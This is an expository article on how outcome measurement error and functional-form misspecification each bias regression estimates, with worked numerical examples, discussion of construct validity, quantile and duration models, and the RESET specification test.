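# Outcome Measurement Error and Functional-Form Misspecification in Econometrics and Machine Learning

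## Two ways a regression can be wrong

Regression is a statistical method for estimating how the average value of one quantity varies with others. Economists use it to study wages, prices and the effects of policies, and many machine-learning systems that predict a number or a category fit functions to data in much the same way. An analyst who runs a regression chooses which shapes the equation may take and which recorded number will represent the outcome being studied. Functional-form misspecification occurs when none of the allowed shapes matches the relationship in the data, and outcome measurement error occurs when the recorded number differs from the actual outcome. Either problem can make predictions inaccurate, but they need different remedies, and a method that removes one can leave the other unchanged.

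### The regression of earnings on schooling

Suppose a survey asks several thousand adults how many years they spent in school and how much they earned last year. Years of schooling is the predictor, x, and earnings are the outcome. People with the same schooling earn very different amounts, so an equation in x alone can't give each person's earnings, but it can give the average at each level of schooling. The regression function gives this average for every value of x.

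The outcome of interest, Y*, is the quantity the analyst wants to explain or predict, whether or not anyone has recorded it. For earnings, Y* is what a person actually earned. The measured outcome, Y, is the number in the data, which here is what the person told the interviewer. Each outcome has its own regression function. Among people with x years of schooling, m*(x) is the average of Y* and m(x) is the average of Y. The outcome error for one person is u = Y − Y*, and its average at a given x is the systematic outcome error, b(x) = m(x) − m*(x).

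The analyst also needs a model class, F, the set of functions from which the fitting procedure may choose. The simplest is the set of straight lines. Least squares then picks one line as follows: for each candidate, take the gap between every person's recorded earnings and the line, square the gaps and add them up; keep the line with the smallest total. Call the result f̂. With the whole population in the survey instead of a sample, the same procedure would arrive at f_F, the best function in the class. (Ding (2024), in *Linear Model and Extensions*, gives this population version a chapter together with the misspecified linear model.) "Best" has an exact meaning. Writing E for the average over the population, the squared gap splits into two parts:

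E[(Y − f(x))²] = E[(Y − m(x))²] + E[(m(x) − f(x))²]

The first part is the spread of recorded earnings around their average at each x, and no choice of f changes it. Minimising the whole expression, which does not contain Y*, therefore means bringing f(x) as close as possible to m(x).

### From the fitted line to the true average

The distance between the fitted function and the average that the analyst wanted is a sum of three differences:

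f̂(x) − m*(x) = [f̂(x) − f_F(x)] + [f_F(x) − m(x)] + [m(x) − m*(x)]

This is an identity, since f_F and m cancel. The difference f̂ − f_F is estimation error, which comes from using a sample instead of the population. The difference f_F − m is form error, which comes from a class too narrow to contain m. The difference m − m* is the systematic outcome error b(x).

An invented example shows how the parts work. Suppose equal numbers of people have 10, 12, 14 and 16 years of schooling. Errors in reported earnings average zero in every group except the people with 16 years, who understate their earnings by an average of $4,000. Amounts in the table are in thousands of dollars.

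| Years of schooling | True average m* | Reported average m | Best straight line f_F | Form error | Systematic outcome error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 30 | 28 | −2 | 0 |
| 12 | 34 | 34 | 36 | +2 | 0 |
| 14 | 42 | 42 | 44 | +2 | 0 |
| 16 | 58 | 54 | 52 | −2 | −4 |

Suppose the true value at 16 years of schooling is 58, but the line fitted to a sample passes through 53. The error of −5 is the sum of +1 of estimation error, −2 of form error and −4 of outcome error. More data shrinks the estimation error and brings the line to 52. A more flexible model, such as a separate average for each level of schooling, then shrinks the form error and brings the prediction to 54. Only a better outcome measure, such as tax records for the same people, can reduce the remaining outcome error.

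In this example, more data made the prediction at 16 years worse, moving it from 53 to 52, because the estimation error had happened to offset part of the other error. A richer class can also make a prediction worse. If people with 12 years of schooling really averaged 36 but reported 34, the straight line would happen to be exactly right there, and the more flexible model would lower the prediction to 34. A richer class also has more to estimate (four averages here, compared with a line's two coefficients), so its estimation error will usually be larger with the same sample.

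Functional-form misspecification means that m lies outside the model class, whether or not m* does. Suppose the true averages lie on a straight line, but the most educated people understate their earnings. The reported averages will then bend. An analyst who adds a curve to the equation to fit them corrects the misspecification but reproduces the misreporting.

### Three faults of an outcome

Outcome errors differ in kind as well as in size. The mildest kind is random noise. Some respondents remember a figure that is too high and others one that is too low, and nothing about them predicts which. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, illustrate noise with measurements of a person's height. The angle of the ruler and the coarseness of its marks disturb every reading, but the average of many readings converges on the true height as long as the ruler is unbiased. Repeating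 a measurement therefore exposes noise. Jacobs and Wallach also retell the case of Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with more than 26 years of experience, whom a statistical model of teacher effectiveness scored at 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next, which is hardly credible as a real change in his effectiveness.

People can also systematically misreport the right quantity. Answers to a question about earnings, for example, can be biased in one direction, or biased differently for different people. Jacobs and Wallach cite a study of dating websites in which both men and women overstated their height, men more often and by larger amounts. Collecting more profiles would not remove this bias, but measuring people's heights directly would.

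An outcome can also be an accurate record of the wrong quantity. Suppose an analyst wants to know how schooling affects socioeconomic status, a person's social and economic position relative to others, and measures it with accurate payroll records of income. An artist with a fortune and a small income will rank far too low. Income here is a proxy, a measured outcome used in place of an outcome of interest that is known to differ from it. Health-care cost used as a proxy for health-care need is another example, with larger consequences.

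Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures the concept it is said to measure. In the strict sense, a measure lacks validity only when it accurately records the wrong quantity, but many writers use the term more broadly. Jacobs and Wallach liken reliability to statistical precision and construct validity to statistical unbiasedness, so systematic misreporting would also count against validity. *Measurement Validity* (Adcock and Collier, 2001) found that some political scientists count only systematic error against validity, while others also hesitate to call scores valid if they contain a lot of random error. The strict sense is useful for regression because it separates errors that better measurement of the same quantity can fix from errors that it can't. A more accurate measure of income would correct misreported income, but it still wouldn't measure social position.

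Whether Y is a misreport of the right quantity or a record of the wrong one depends on what the analyst declares Y* to be, and so does the size of the error. Britain's Universal Credit benefits system added up the wages that reached a claimant's account in a one-month window starting from the date of the claim. Human Rights Watch, whose report Jacobs and Wallach discuss, pointed out that someone paid £1,000 on 30 March and again on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month. That figure is correct if Y* is the total deposited in the window, but twice the true value if Y* is the monthly wage.

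### Classical and nonclassical error

Econometricians classify outcome errors by what they are correlated with. Classical error has a mean of zero and is unrelated to the true outcome, to the predictors and to the regression disturbance, which is the part of the true outcome that the predictors leave unexplained. Definitions vary slightly. *Mismeasured Variables in Econometric Analysis* (Hausman, 2001) requires the error to be uncorrelated with the true variables and with the disturbance. *Measurement error in survey data* (Bound, Brown and Mathiowetz, 2001) also rules out a correlation with the errors in other variables, and *Measurement Errors* (Cameron and Trivedi, 2014) states the zero mean explicitly. The standard example is random noise in reported earnings. It averages out at every level of schooling, so m and m* coincide, but the estimate is less precise.

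Nonclassical error is related to the true outcome, the predictors or other errors. It can arise even when respondents are honest. *Bias from Classical and Other Forms of Measurement Error* analyzes the case of respondents who know they are unsure of the exact answer and give their best estimate. Because a good estimate based on partial information stays closer to the average than the truth does, people with very high earnings tend to guess too low and people with very low earnings too high. The error is therefore related to the true value, even though it is unrelated to the reported value. Econometricians call this pattern mean-reverting error.

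Misclassification of a yes-or-no outcome cannot be classical error. If a survey records whether someone changed jobs, with yes as 1 and no as 0, a mistake can only lower the value when the true answer is yes and raise it when the true answer is no. Two misclassification rates describe these errors: a0, the chance that a true no is recorded as a yes, and a1, the chance that a true yes is recorded as a no.

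### Concepts that no instrument records

For earnings, an analyst can sometimes compute Y − Y*, at least approximately, from validation data, which contain both the usual measure and a more trusted one for the same cases. Bound, Brown and colleagues (1989) report two such studies in *Measurement Error in Cross-Sectional and Longitudinal Labor Market Surveys*. An analyst can't compute the difference this way for anxiety, teacher effectiveness or socioeconomic status, because they lack a measure that is more trusted than the usual one.

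The term construct validity comes from psychologists' early attempt to deal with this problem. Between 1950 and 1954, a committee of the American Psychological Association worked out what a test's makers should investigate before publication. The established procedure was to correlate the test with a criterion, an outside measure of the quality of interest. A subcommittee of Paul Meehl and R. C. Challman first formulated the idea of construct validity for tests that had no such criterion. Cronbach and Meehl (1955) gave a full account of it in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*. They held that construct validity needs investigation whenever no criterion is "accepted as entirely adequate to define the quality to be measured". If tests could be validated only against criteria, each inadequate criterion would need validating against a better one, without end.

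Their example is a test for "compulsive rigidity" with a psychiatrist's rating as the criterion. Questioning reveals that the psychiatrist called one patient rigid partly because the man leaned over to straighten a desk blotter. Both the rating and the test sample behaviour, and neither is the trait itself. If two measures of a construct disagree more than expected, we cannot tell from the disagreement alone whether the fault lies in one measure, the other, or the idea of the construct. Subtracting one measure from the other would not give Y − Y*.

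A set of predictions takes the place of subtraction. Cronbach and Meehl proposed testing whether a measure behaves as implied by its construct's nomological network, the system of laws that connects the construct to other constructs and to observable facts. They imagine a test that correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. This correlation fits both anxiety and academic ambition. Ambition looks unlikely once the test is also found to correlate 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, and almost zero with social class or vocational aims. Such evidence can sometimes bound how much of the reliable variation in scores reflects the construct. If creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge, then at least 16 per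 cent (0.40 squared) of the reliable variation in its scores has nothing to do with creativity. A correlation of 0.60 with a relevant laboratory task suggests, more tentatively, that at least 36 per cent does reflect creativity. The resulting range of 36 to 84 per cent is informative, but it does not give the error in each person's score.

A measure can come to have more authority than the criterion it was first checked against. People first valued the mercury thermometer because it roughly agreed with how hot things felt. It then proved more consistent than touch, physical theory explained why, and people stopped using touch to judge thermometers. So a construct that lacks a criterion now may gain one later, but only once there is a good deal of accepted theory about it.

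Adcock and Collier explain the difficulty by separating four levels. The background concept is all the meanings people give a word such as "democracy" or, in the schooling example, "economic success". The systematized concept is the one definition a researcher adopts. Indicators are the procedures for scoring cases, and scores are the results. Y is a score, while Y* is defined by the systematized concept, two levels up, where there are no scores. Adcock and Collier also insist on separating two disputes that analysts easily confuse: whether the scores fit the definition, and whether the definition was a good choice. Validation addresses only the first.

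With a pure construct, even the units of the error depend on an assumption. Jacobs and Wallach write s for socioeconomic status and i for income, and note that an analyst may posit s = i, or i = 4s², or a random relation between the two. If someone's income is correctly recorded as 40 (thousand), then assuming s = i makes their status 40 and the error zero by stipulation, while assuming i = 4s² makes their status about 3.2. Income data cannot show which assumption is right. Jacobs and Wallach therefore treat construct validity as a matter of degree that rests on several sorts of evidence, including whether the measure covers the whole concept and whether it agrees with other measures that are already trusted. Those other measures need to be trusted already because measures can agree while sharing the same flaw. For example, risk scores for criminal defendants that all rely on arrests would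 probably agree with one another, and their agreement would hide the difference between arrests and crimes.

According to Schimmack, in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, few researchers do the tests that Cronbach and Meehl recommended long ago, and the construct validity of many popular psychological measures is unknown. AI researchers have taken up the same tools. *Neither Valid nor Reliable* (2025) applies Jacobs and Wallach's criteria to the use of language models as judges, and *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI* (2025) builds on Adcock and Collier's steps for turning a concept into a score.

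### Training labels as measured outcomes

Supervised learning, the branch of machine learning closest to regression, fits a function to past examples that each carry a label, Y. The perceptron, an image classifier that Frank Rosenblatt developed in 1957, adjusted its coefficients whenever its classification of an image differed from the label (Hardt and Recht 2021, *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*). Modern systems have far richer model classes, which reduces form error, and often far more data, which reduces estimation error, but they still learn to predict the label. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues 2023) uses the same notation of Y* and Y for tools that support human decisions, where re-arrest stands in for reoffending or a manager's review for job performance. It divides the work into a measurement step, which settles what will represent Y*, and a prediction step, which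 learns to predict that stand-in from x. Developers can check the prediction step on held-out data, examples that they kept back from training. Held-out data cannot check the measurement step, because those examples carry the same kind of label and also lack Y*. A developer who adopts whatever label the data contain has still taken the measurement step, by implicitly assuming that Y equals Y*.

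## What each error does to an estimate

An analyst who fits a straight line usually wants its slope, the change in the average outcome that goes with a one-unit increase in the predictor. When the relationship is curved, the slope still correctly summarizes the recorded data, but its value depends on which people the data cover. Error in measuring the outcome may leave the slope right or make it too small, too large or entirely spurious, depending on what the error is related to.

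### The best straight line through a curve

Least squares has a definite target even when the averages m(x) do not lie on a line. With one predictor, the slope of the best line f_F is

β = Cov(X, Y) / Var(X) = Cov(X, m(X)) / Var(X)

where Cov stands for covariance and Var for variance. The two expressions are equal because the scatter of individual outcomes around m(X) is uncorrelated with X. Statisticians call this line the best linear approximation to m. Brannath and Scharpenberg (2014), in *Interpretation of Linear Regression Coefficients under Mean Model Miss-Specifications*, start from a result that Halbert White published in 1980: as the sample grows, the fitted coefficients converge on those of this line, whatever the shape of m.

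When a straight line is fitted to a curve, its slope depends on how the predictor is distributed. Suppose m(x) = x² and the outcomes have no scatter. One population has equal numbers of people at x = 0, 1 and 2, with outcomes 0, 1 and 4. The deviations of x from its mean are −1, 0 and 1, so the slope is (−1×0 + 0×1 + 1×4) / (1 + 0 + 1) = 2. A second population has equal numbers at x = 2, 3 and 4, with outcomes 4, 9 and 16, so its slope is (−4 + 16) / 2 = 6. Brannath and Scharpenberg's general formula gives the same results. For a quadratic curve and a symmetrically distributed predictor, the slope equals the coefficient on x plus twice the coefficient on x² times the mean of x, which is 0 + 2 × 1 × 1 = 2 in the first population and 0 + 2 × 1 × 3 = 6 in the second.

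If the analyst adds x² to the equation, the model class contains m. The coefficients are then the same in both populations, 0 on x and 1 on x².

Buja, Berk and colleagues (2014), in *Models as Approximations, Part I*, prove that the best line depends on the distribution of the predictors if and only if m is nonlinear. Two studies can therefore fit the same equation to populations with the same m and still get different slopes. Researchers who pool studies call such differences parameter heterogeneity and may look for a cause in how people respond, when the actual cause is that the studies covered different ranges of x. A narrow range also makes the nonlinearity hard to detect, because almost any smooth curve looks straight over a short stretch.

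Berk, Buja and colleagues (2018), in *Assumption Lean Regression*, imagine a study of men and women in one industry where the relationship between education and average income is the same curve for both groups. If the women and the men are concentrated at different levels of education, straight lines fitted to each group will have different slopes. An analyst might conclude that employers reward women's education differently, although the groups differ only in how much education they have. A plot would probably reveal the mistake if there were only one predictor, but the mistake is very hard to see when there are many.

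Form error also affects the standard error, the usual measure of how much an estimate varies from sample to sample. In the population at 0, 1 and 2, a sample of people only at 0 and 1 gives a slope of 1, and a sample of people only at 1 and 2 gives a slope of 3. The slope varies even though x determines every outcome exactly. The textbook standard error omits this variation because it assumes that the line has the right shape and that the scatter around it is constant. White's "sandwich" estimator, which weights each observation's squared residual by the position of its predictors, is valid in large samples without either assumption.

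Buja and colleagues compared conventional and corrected standard errors in a regression of homelessness on the characteristics of 505 census tracts in Los Angeles. With the correction, the ratio of the coefficient to its standard error fell from 2.82 to 1.53 for the share of industrial buildings, below the conventional threshold of about 2. For median income, the ratio grew in size, from −0.98 to −1.70. The correction can therefore raise or lower a standard error, and unequal scatter may account for part of the change.

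### Whether a misspecified coefficient is worth interpreting

A valid standard error does not make the coefficient useful. The statistician David Freedman objected in 2006 that when a model is seriously wrong, the sandwich estimator may correct the variance, but the parameters themselves "are likely to be meaningless". Brannath and Scharpenberg think this scepticism is justified unless someone can say what the coefficient means. They propose interpreting it as how the population's average outcome changes when the mix of people changes, rather than what happens to a person whose x rises.

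Suppose a tenth of the people in the population at 0, 1 and 2 move from 0 to 2. The average of x rises by 0.2 and the average outcome by 0.4, so the ratio is 2, which is the fitted slope. The same shift from 2 to 4 in the other population raises the average outcome by 1.2, for a ratio of 6. In both shifts, the change in the share of people at each value is linear in x. If any change in the shares is allowed, up to a common limit on its size, the largest change in the average outcome divided by the largest change in the average of x is about 2.08 in the first population. The fitted slope of 2 is slightly lower, so it is a slightly cautious measure of association.

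Berk and colleagues defend the straight line on more practical grounds. An analyst who keeps transforming variables and adding terms until the diagnostics look clean has used the data to choose the model, which invalidates the usual tests on it. A theory may also call for a particular equation, or the predictors needed to complete the model may be unavailable. Berk and colleagues still want analysts to run diagnostics and limit their conclusions accordingly.

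Hector (2026), in *How useful is a wrong model?*, agrees with the sceptics that the coefficient is uninterpretable when the model does not fit, but still uses the model to estimate each observation's mean outcome. She takes a weighted average of the recorded outcome, which is unbiased but noisy, and the fitted value, which is less noisy but biased. The weight on the recorded outcome that minimises the total squared error is B / (B + σ²), where σ² is the variance of the noise and B is essentially the average squared bias of the model. The fitted value therefore gets some weight even when the model is wrong, as long as there is noise. However, B and σ² are both unknown, and the data do not identify them separately without further assumptions.

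The x² example supports only limited use of the coefficient. The slope of 2 is correct for the first population but a poor guide to the second, so an analyst who reports it should also report how the predictors were distributed. But all these proposals concern how best to summarise m, and none of them reduces outcome error.

### Random error in the outcome

To isolate outcome error, suppose the true relationship really is a straight line:

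Y* = α + θX + v

Here θ is the true slope and v is the regression disturbance, which is unrelated to X. The analyst records Y = Y* + u and regresses Y on X. Substituting gives Y = α + θX + (v + u), so the slope in the population is

Cov(X, Y) / Var(X) = θ + Cov(X, u) / Var(X)

Classical error is unrelated to X, so the last term is zero and the slope stays at θ. The error only adds to the scatter around the line. In a large sample of n people, the standard error of the slope is approximately √[(Var(v) + Var(u)) / (n Var(X))]. If the recording error has as much variance as the disturbance, the standard error grows by a factor of √2, or about 41 per cent, and the analyst needs twice as many people to recover the lost precision. Hausman notes that the t-statistic falls, as does R², the share of the outcome's variance that the regression accounts for.

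The same noise in the predictor shrinks the estimated slope. It multiplies the slope by the share of the recorded predictor's variance that isn't noise, so if a fifth of the variance is noise, a slope of 0.10 becomes 0.08. Hausman calls this shrinkage the "Iron Law of Econometrics" because estimates are usually smaller than expected. If both variables contain independent noise, the outcome noise makes the estimate less precise but doesn't change the amount of shrinkage. This is why the textbook rule is to worry about errors in predictors and tolerate errors in outcomes, but the rule holds only if Cov(X, u) is zero.

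### Error related to the outcome or the predictor

Now let the error depend on the true outcome and on the predictor:

u = δY* + λX + e

where e is random noise unrelated to X. A negative δ is mean-reverting error. A positive λ means that among people with the same true earnings, those with more schooling report more. Adding u to Y* gives Y = (1 + δ)Y* + λX + e. Replacing Y* with α + θX + v then gives

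Y = (1 + δ)α + [(1 + δ)θ + λ]X + (1 + δ)v + e

The estimated slope is therefore (1 + δ)θ + λ. Suppose the outcome is the logarithm of earnings and θ is 0.10, so each year of schooling goes with roughly 10 per cent higher earnings. The error coefficients below are invented, but studies can estimate real ones from validation data.

| δ | λ | Estimated slope when θ = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
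| −0.2 | 0 | 0.08 |
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| −0.2 | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| −0.2 | 0.02 | 0.10 |

With δ = −0.2 and λ = 0.03, δ alone moves the slope by 0.02 and λ alone moves it by 0.03 in the opposite direction, so together they move it by only 0.01. If λ is 0.02, the two errors cancel exactly. A slope close to the truth therefore does not prove that the outcome is well measured, and correcting only one of two offsetting errors can make the estimate worse.

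If schooling has no effect (θ = 0), δ cannot create one, because it only rescales the true slope. The estimated slope then equals λ, and any nonzero λ will be statistically significant with enough data.

The regression output may not look weaker either. If δ is the only error, every recorded outcome is 80 per cent of the true one. The slope and its standard error both shrink by 20 per cent, so the t-statistic and R² are the same as they would be with perfect data. The averages of the recorded outcome still lie on a straight line, so the linear form is correct even though the slope is wrong.

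### When respondents report their best guess

*Bias from Classical and Other Forms of Measurement Error*, by Dean Hyslop and Guido Imbens, shows that the textbook rule reverses when respondents report their best guess. Error in the outcome then biases the slope toward zero, while error in the predictor causes no bias.

To see why the outcome slope shrinks, suppose each person has a noisy memory of last year's earnings and otherwise knows only the average and spread of earnings in general. If true earnings account for 80 per cent of the variance of the memories, and earnings and memory errors are both normally distributed, the person's best estimate is 80 per cent of the way from the general average to the remembered figure. When people report that estimate, δ is −0.2 and λ is zero in the notation above, and a true slope of 0.10 becomes 0.08. Reporting the raw memory instead would produce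 classical error and leave the slope at 0.10.

When the predictor is years of schooling, people who report 12 as their best guess may have more or less, but if the guesses are good, their true average is 12. If the relationship between schooling and earnings is a straight line, their average earnings are then the earnings that go with 12 years. But raw noisy reports usually shrink the estimated slope, because people who report a very high figure have, on average, less schooling than they report.

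Both results depend on what the respondent knows. Suppose people also know how earnings vary with schooling and use this when they guess their own earnings. A graduate who only roughly remembers their earnings then adjusts toward the average for graduates instead of the average for everyone. Within each level of schooling the guesses are right on average, so the slope is unbiased. If the graduate moves 80 per cent of the way from the graduates' average to the remembered figure, δ is −0.2 and λ is 0.02, the case in which the errors cancel. The slope is therefore biased toward zero only if respondents' guesses leave out some information that the predictor contains. Most people know their own schooling, but it is much less clear whether they use it in this way when an interviewer asks about earnings.

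The result for the predictor also holds only if the guess is unrelated to the disturbance in the outcome. A respondent who works out last year's hours from a remembered salary would violate this condition in a regression of salary on hours. The working-paper version of *Bias from Classical and Other Forms of Measurement Error* finds that errors of this sort can make slopes too large as well as too small. It also notes that instrumental variables, a common remedy for noisy predictors that uses a further variable related to the true predictor but not to the error, can introduce bias when applied to best guesses, since the method may correct for shrinkage that never took place. Hyslop and Imbens calculate that the returns to education consistent with known amounts of error can span a wide range, especially if the errors in the two reports are correlated.

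Statisticians sometimes make the best guess themselves. To measure how much a school adds to its pupils' test scores, they often pull a noisy estimate for each school toward the overall average and then use the result as a predictor. *Empirical Bayes shrinkage (mostly) does not correct* (2025) shows that this removes the bias from noise only under certain conditions, although it reports that empirical researchers commonly believe the bias is removed. The algebra suggests that one condition is that the error in the guess must also be unrelated to any other predictors in the regression.

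Nalewaik (2008), in *Lack of Signal Error (LoSE) and Implications for OLS Regression*, applies the same idea to government statistics. The first estimate of a quarter's growth in gross domestic product (GDP) comes out before the agency has data on many parts of the economy. Nalewaik models it as

Y = E(Y* | Z) + ε

where Z is the information the agency has and ε is classical noise. The missing information is ζ = Y* − E(Y* | Z), and the variance of the estimate is Var(Y*) − Var(ζ) + Var(ε). Classical error can only add variance. Early estimates of GDP growth vary less than the revised ones, so if the revisions bring the figures closer to the truth, the early errors cannot be purely classical.

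The slope shrinks when the predictors contain some of the information missing from the measured outcome, as stock and bond prices might. Nalewaik tested this by regressing several measures of growth on the same asset prices. The coefficients rose when he replaced early GDP estimates with revised ones, and rose again when he used gross domestic income, which should equal GDP but comes from different source data. The differences were often statistically significant. Classical error in the outcome would not produce this pattern.

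True growth is unobserved, so the case for preferring the income measure is indirect. Nalewaik points out that it grows faster than GDP in expansions and more slowly around recessions, so it separates good times from bad more sharply. He calculates from a comparison of the two measures that GDP growth has missed at least 30 per cent of the variance of true growth since 1984. Missing information also makes the residuals less variable, so the standard errors are smaller than they would be with the true outcome. This can make an analyst too confident, unlike classical error, which makes an analyst too cautious.

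### One-sided errors

Measurement errors in some outcomes are mostly in one direction. Millimet and Parmeter (2019), in *Accounting for Skewed or One-Sided Measurement Error in the Dependent Variable*, collect examples from political science. Counts of convicted officials miss the corruption that prosecutors don't discover. In American elections from 1964 to 1990, between 13 and 25 per cent of survey respondents who said they had voted had not, while at most 4 per cent of those who said they had not voted had done so. Puerto Rico's official death toll from Hurricane Maria was 64 in December 2017, but one later study estimated 4,645 deaths.

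Errors like these have a nonzero mean, but that alone does not bias a slope. Suppose an analyst asks whether mobile-phone coverage affects deaths in a civil war, and the true average is 100 deaths per district with or without coverage. If officials miss 25 deaths in every district, the recorded average is 75 in both groups. The slope is correctly zero, and the intercept is 25 too low, which matters only if the analyst also wants to know how many people died. Now suppose officials miss 40 deaths in each district without coverage and only 10 in each district with it. The recorded averages are then 60 and 90, so phones appear to add 30 deaths per district.

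Unequal spread is more dangerous with one-sided error than with symmetric error. Symmetric errors that are larger in some places than in others still average zero everywhere, so they reduce only precision. The average of a one-sided error normally grows with its spread. For the half-normal distribution, a bell curve folded at zero, the mean is about 0.8 times the standard deviation of the original curve, so doubling that standard deviation doubles the mean. If the spread of an undercount varies with a predictor, its mean does too, which biases the slope. Millimet and Parmeter show that the same problem arises with skewed errors that go both ways.

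### Quantiles and durations

Purely random error in the outcome does not bias a linear regression, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages and the noise averages zero. This textbook rule does not hold for yes-or-no outcomes or for quantile regression, which estimates how a chosen percentile of the outcome, such as the 90th, varies with the predictors. Percentiles do not generally add up the way averages do. Economists use quantile regression to ask whether schooling matters more for people who earn a lot, given their schooling, than for people who earn little.

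Suppose earnings are normally distributed, and one more year of schooling raises the mean by 2 (thousand dollars) and the standard deviation from 3 to 4. The 90th percentile lies 1.28 standard deviations above the mean, so it rises by 2 + 1.28 = 3.28. The 10th percentile rises by only 0.72. Now add independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 4. Variances add, so the two standard deviations become 5 and about 5.66, which differ by 0.66 instead of 1. The estimated effect is still 2 at the median, but it is now 2.84 at the 90th percentile and 1.16 at the 10th, so the effect of schooling looks more uniform than it is.

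Hausman described this pull toward the median in 2001 and left a solution to future research. Hausman, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Errors in the Dependent Variable of Quantile Regression Models*, measured it in 500 simulated datasets of 100,000 observations each. The true coefficient on one predictor rose with the percentile. Adding each average bias to the true value gives the following estimates:

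| Percentile | True coefficient | Noise variance 4 | Noise variance 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 1.105 | 1.261 | 1.367 |
| 25th | 1.284 | 1.410 | 1.498 |
| 50th | 1.649 | 1.676 | 1.691 |
| 75th | 2.117 | 2.000 | 1.917 |
| 90th | 2.460 | 2.245 | 2.107 |

With the larger noise, the gap between the 10th and 90th percentiles shrinks from 1.355 to 0.740. Because the samples are large, imprecision does not explain the shrinkage.

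Hausman and colleagues used American wage data to estimate the regression coefficients and the distribution of the measurement error together. For the year 2000, conventional quantile regression estimates that the return to education was about twice as high for the highest earners at each level of schooling as elsewhere in the distribution. With the correction, it was more than three times as high. The correction assumes that the error is independent of both true wages and the predictors. That assumption fails if high earners tend to under-report their wages and low earners tend to over-report them, so the direction of the change is more credible than its size.

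Duration models, which explain how long something such as a spell of unemployment lasts, have a similar weakness. They often model the hazard, the chance that a spell ends in the next period given that it has lasted until now. When people misreport the length of their spells, the group recorded as still out of work after ten weeks includes some who had already found jobs and omits others who had not. Hausman reports that conventional estimates are then usually biased toward zero. The exception is the Weibull model, which requires a hazard that only rises or only falls over time, but this exception does not cover spells that are unfinished when the data end. Jason Abrevaya and Hausman developed estimators that avoid the bias if people with longer true spells also tend to report longer ones.

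Errors in reported unemployment duration are not purely random. In the Current Population Survey, a large American household survey, about 37 per cent of unemployed workers overstated how long they had been out of work. Errors were more common for longer spells, and many answers clustered at whole months, such as four or eight weeks. In conventional models, higher unemployment benefits commonly have a statistically significant positive effect on the length of unemployment. When Abrevaya and Hausman allowed for misreporting, the effect became much smaller and statistically insignificant. Correcting a simple bias toward zero would have made the effect larger, so an analyst cannot assume that the true effect is larger than the estimate just because the outcome is noisy.

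## What the regression data alone can reveal

An analyst usually has only the regression data, which contain X and Y but not Y*. With enough observations, these data show the shape of m and can therefore rule out a straight line. They cannot show how far m is from m* without an assumption about how the outcome error arises.

### How a form test works

If the recorded averages really lie on a straight line, the residuals (the gaps between the recorded outcomes and the line) average zero at every value of the predictors. Ramsey (1969) showed that a variety of mistakes in specifying a regression give the residuals a nonzero mean, and he developed four tests for such mistakes. Economists still use one of them, the regression specification error test, or RESET. In its usual form it has four steps:

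1. Fit the equation by least squares and compute the fitted value for each observation.
2. Add the squares and cubes of the fitted values to the equation as two further predictors, and fit it again.
3. Compute F = [(S₀ − S₁) / 2] / [S₁ / (n − k)], where S₀ and S₁ are the sums of squared residuals before and after the addition, n is the number of observations and k is the number of coefficients in the larger equation.
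4. Reject the original equation if F is larger than it would be in 95 per cent of samples from a population where that equation is right.

Using fitted values keeps the number of added terms small. Three predictors have three squares and three pairwise products, but the square of the fitted value combines all six in one term.

*Regression Specification Error Test (RESET test)* (2014), a set of teaching slides, applies the test to house prices, with lot size, floor area and number of bedrooms as predictors. With prices and areas in their original units, F is 4.67, above the critical value of 3.11 (p = 0.012). With price, lot size and floor area in logarithms, F falls to 2.57 (p = 0.083). At the 5 per cent level, an analyst would reject the first equation but not the second, although a p-value of 0.083 does not prove that the second is right.

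An analyst can also compare the line with a more flexible fit. In the schooling example, the analyst estimates average earnings separately for each level of schooling, then uses both the line and these averages to predict the earnings of people left out of the estimation. In a large sample, the mean squared error of the line exceeds that of the separate averages by E[(m(X) − f_F(X))²], the average squared form error. The form errors were −2, 2, 2 and −2, so the excess is 4. When a predictor takes many values, a smooth curve or a machine-learning model can replace the separate averages.

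This comparison usually needs more data than RESET, but it can detect departures that RESET misses. Suppose earnings rise linearly with schooling and follow a symmetric U-shape in a second, unrelated predictor. The fitted equation is almost flat in the second predictor, so the fitted values depend almost entirely on schooling, and their squares capture almost none of the U-shape.

Both methods compare f_F with m, and neither uses Y*, so a good result is possible even when the outcome error is large. For example, the equation would pass in the earlier case where every recorded outcome is 80 per cent of the true one.

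### Two worlds with the same data

A bad result is just as hard to interpret. Suppose X takes the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often, and the recorded averages are m(x) = x + x² − 2/3. The best straight line is f_F(x) = x, because x² is uncorrelated with x here and averages 2/3. These data could come from either of two worlds, in which v is a disturbance unrelated to X:

- In World A, the true outcome is Y* = X + X² − 2/3 + v, and the measurement is perfect.
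- In World B, the true outcome is Y* = X + v, and the measurement adds an error of u = X² − 2/3.

In both worlds, the recorded outcome is Y = X + X² − 2/3 + v.

| x | Recorded average m | Best straight line | True average in World A | True average in World B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −2/3 | −1 | −2/3 | −1 |
| 0 | −2/3 | 0 | −2/3 | 0 |
| 1 | 4/3 | 1 | 4/3 | 1 |

With a large sample, RESET will correctly reject the straight line in both worlds, because m is curved in both. Adding x² to the equation will then match the recorded averages exactly. This reduces the mean squared error, measured against the true averages, from [(1/3)² + (2/3)² + (1/3)²] / 3 = 2/9 to zero in World A, but increases it from zero to 2/9 in World B, where the straight line was already right.

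No test based only on a sample of X and Y can distinguish World A from World B, because the samples have the same distribution in both. Any rule that uses such a sample to choose between "A" and "B" will return "A" equally often in both worlds. A rule that correctly returns "A" 95 per cent of the time in World A will therefore also return "A" 95 per cent of the time in World B, where it is wrong, however large the sample.

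The error in World B averages zero overall and is uncorrelated with X, so the line has the correct slope. But the average error still varies with X, which makes the recorded averages curve away from the line.

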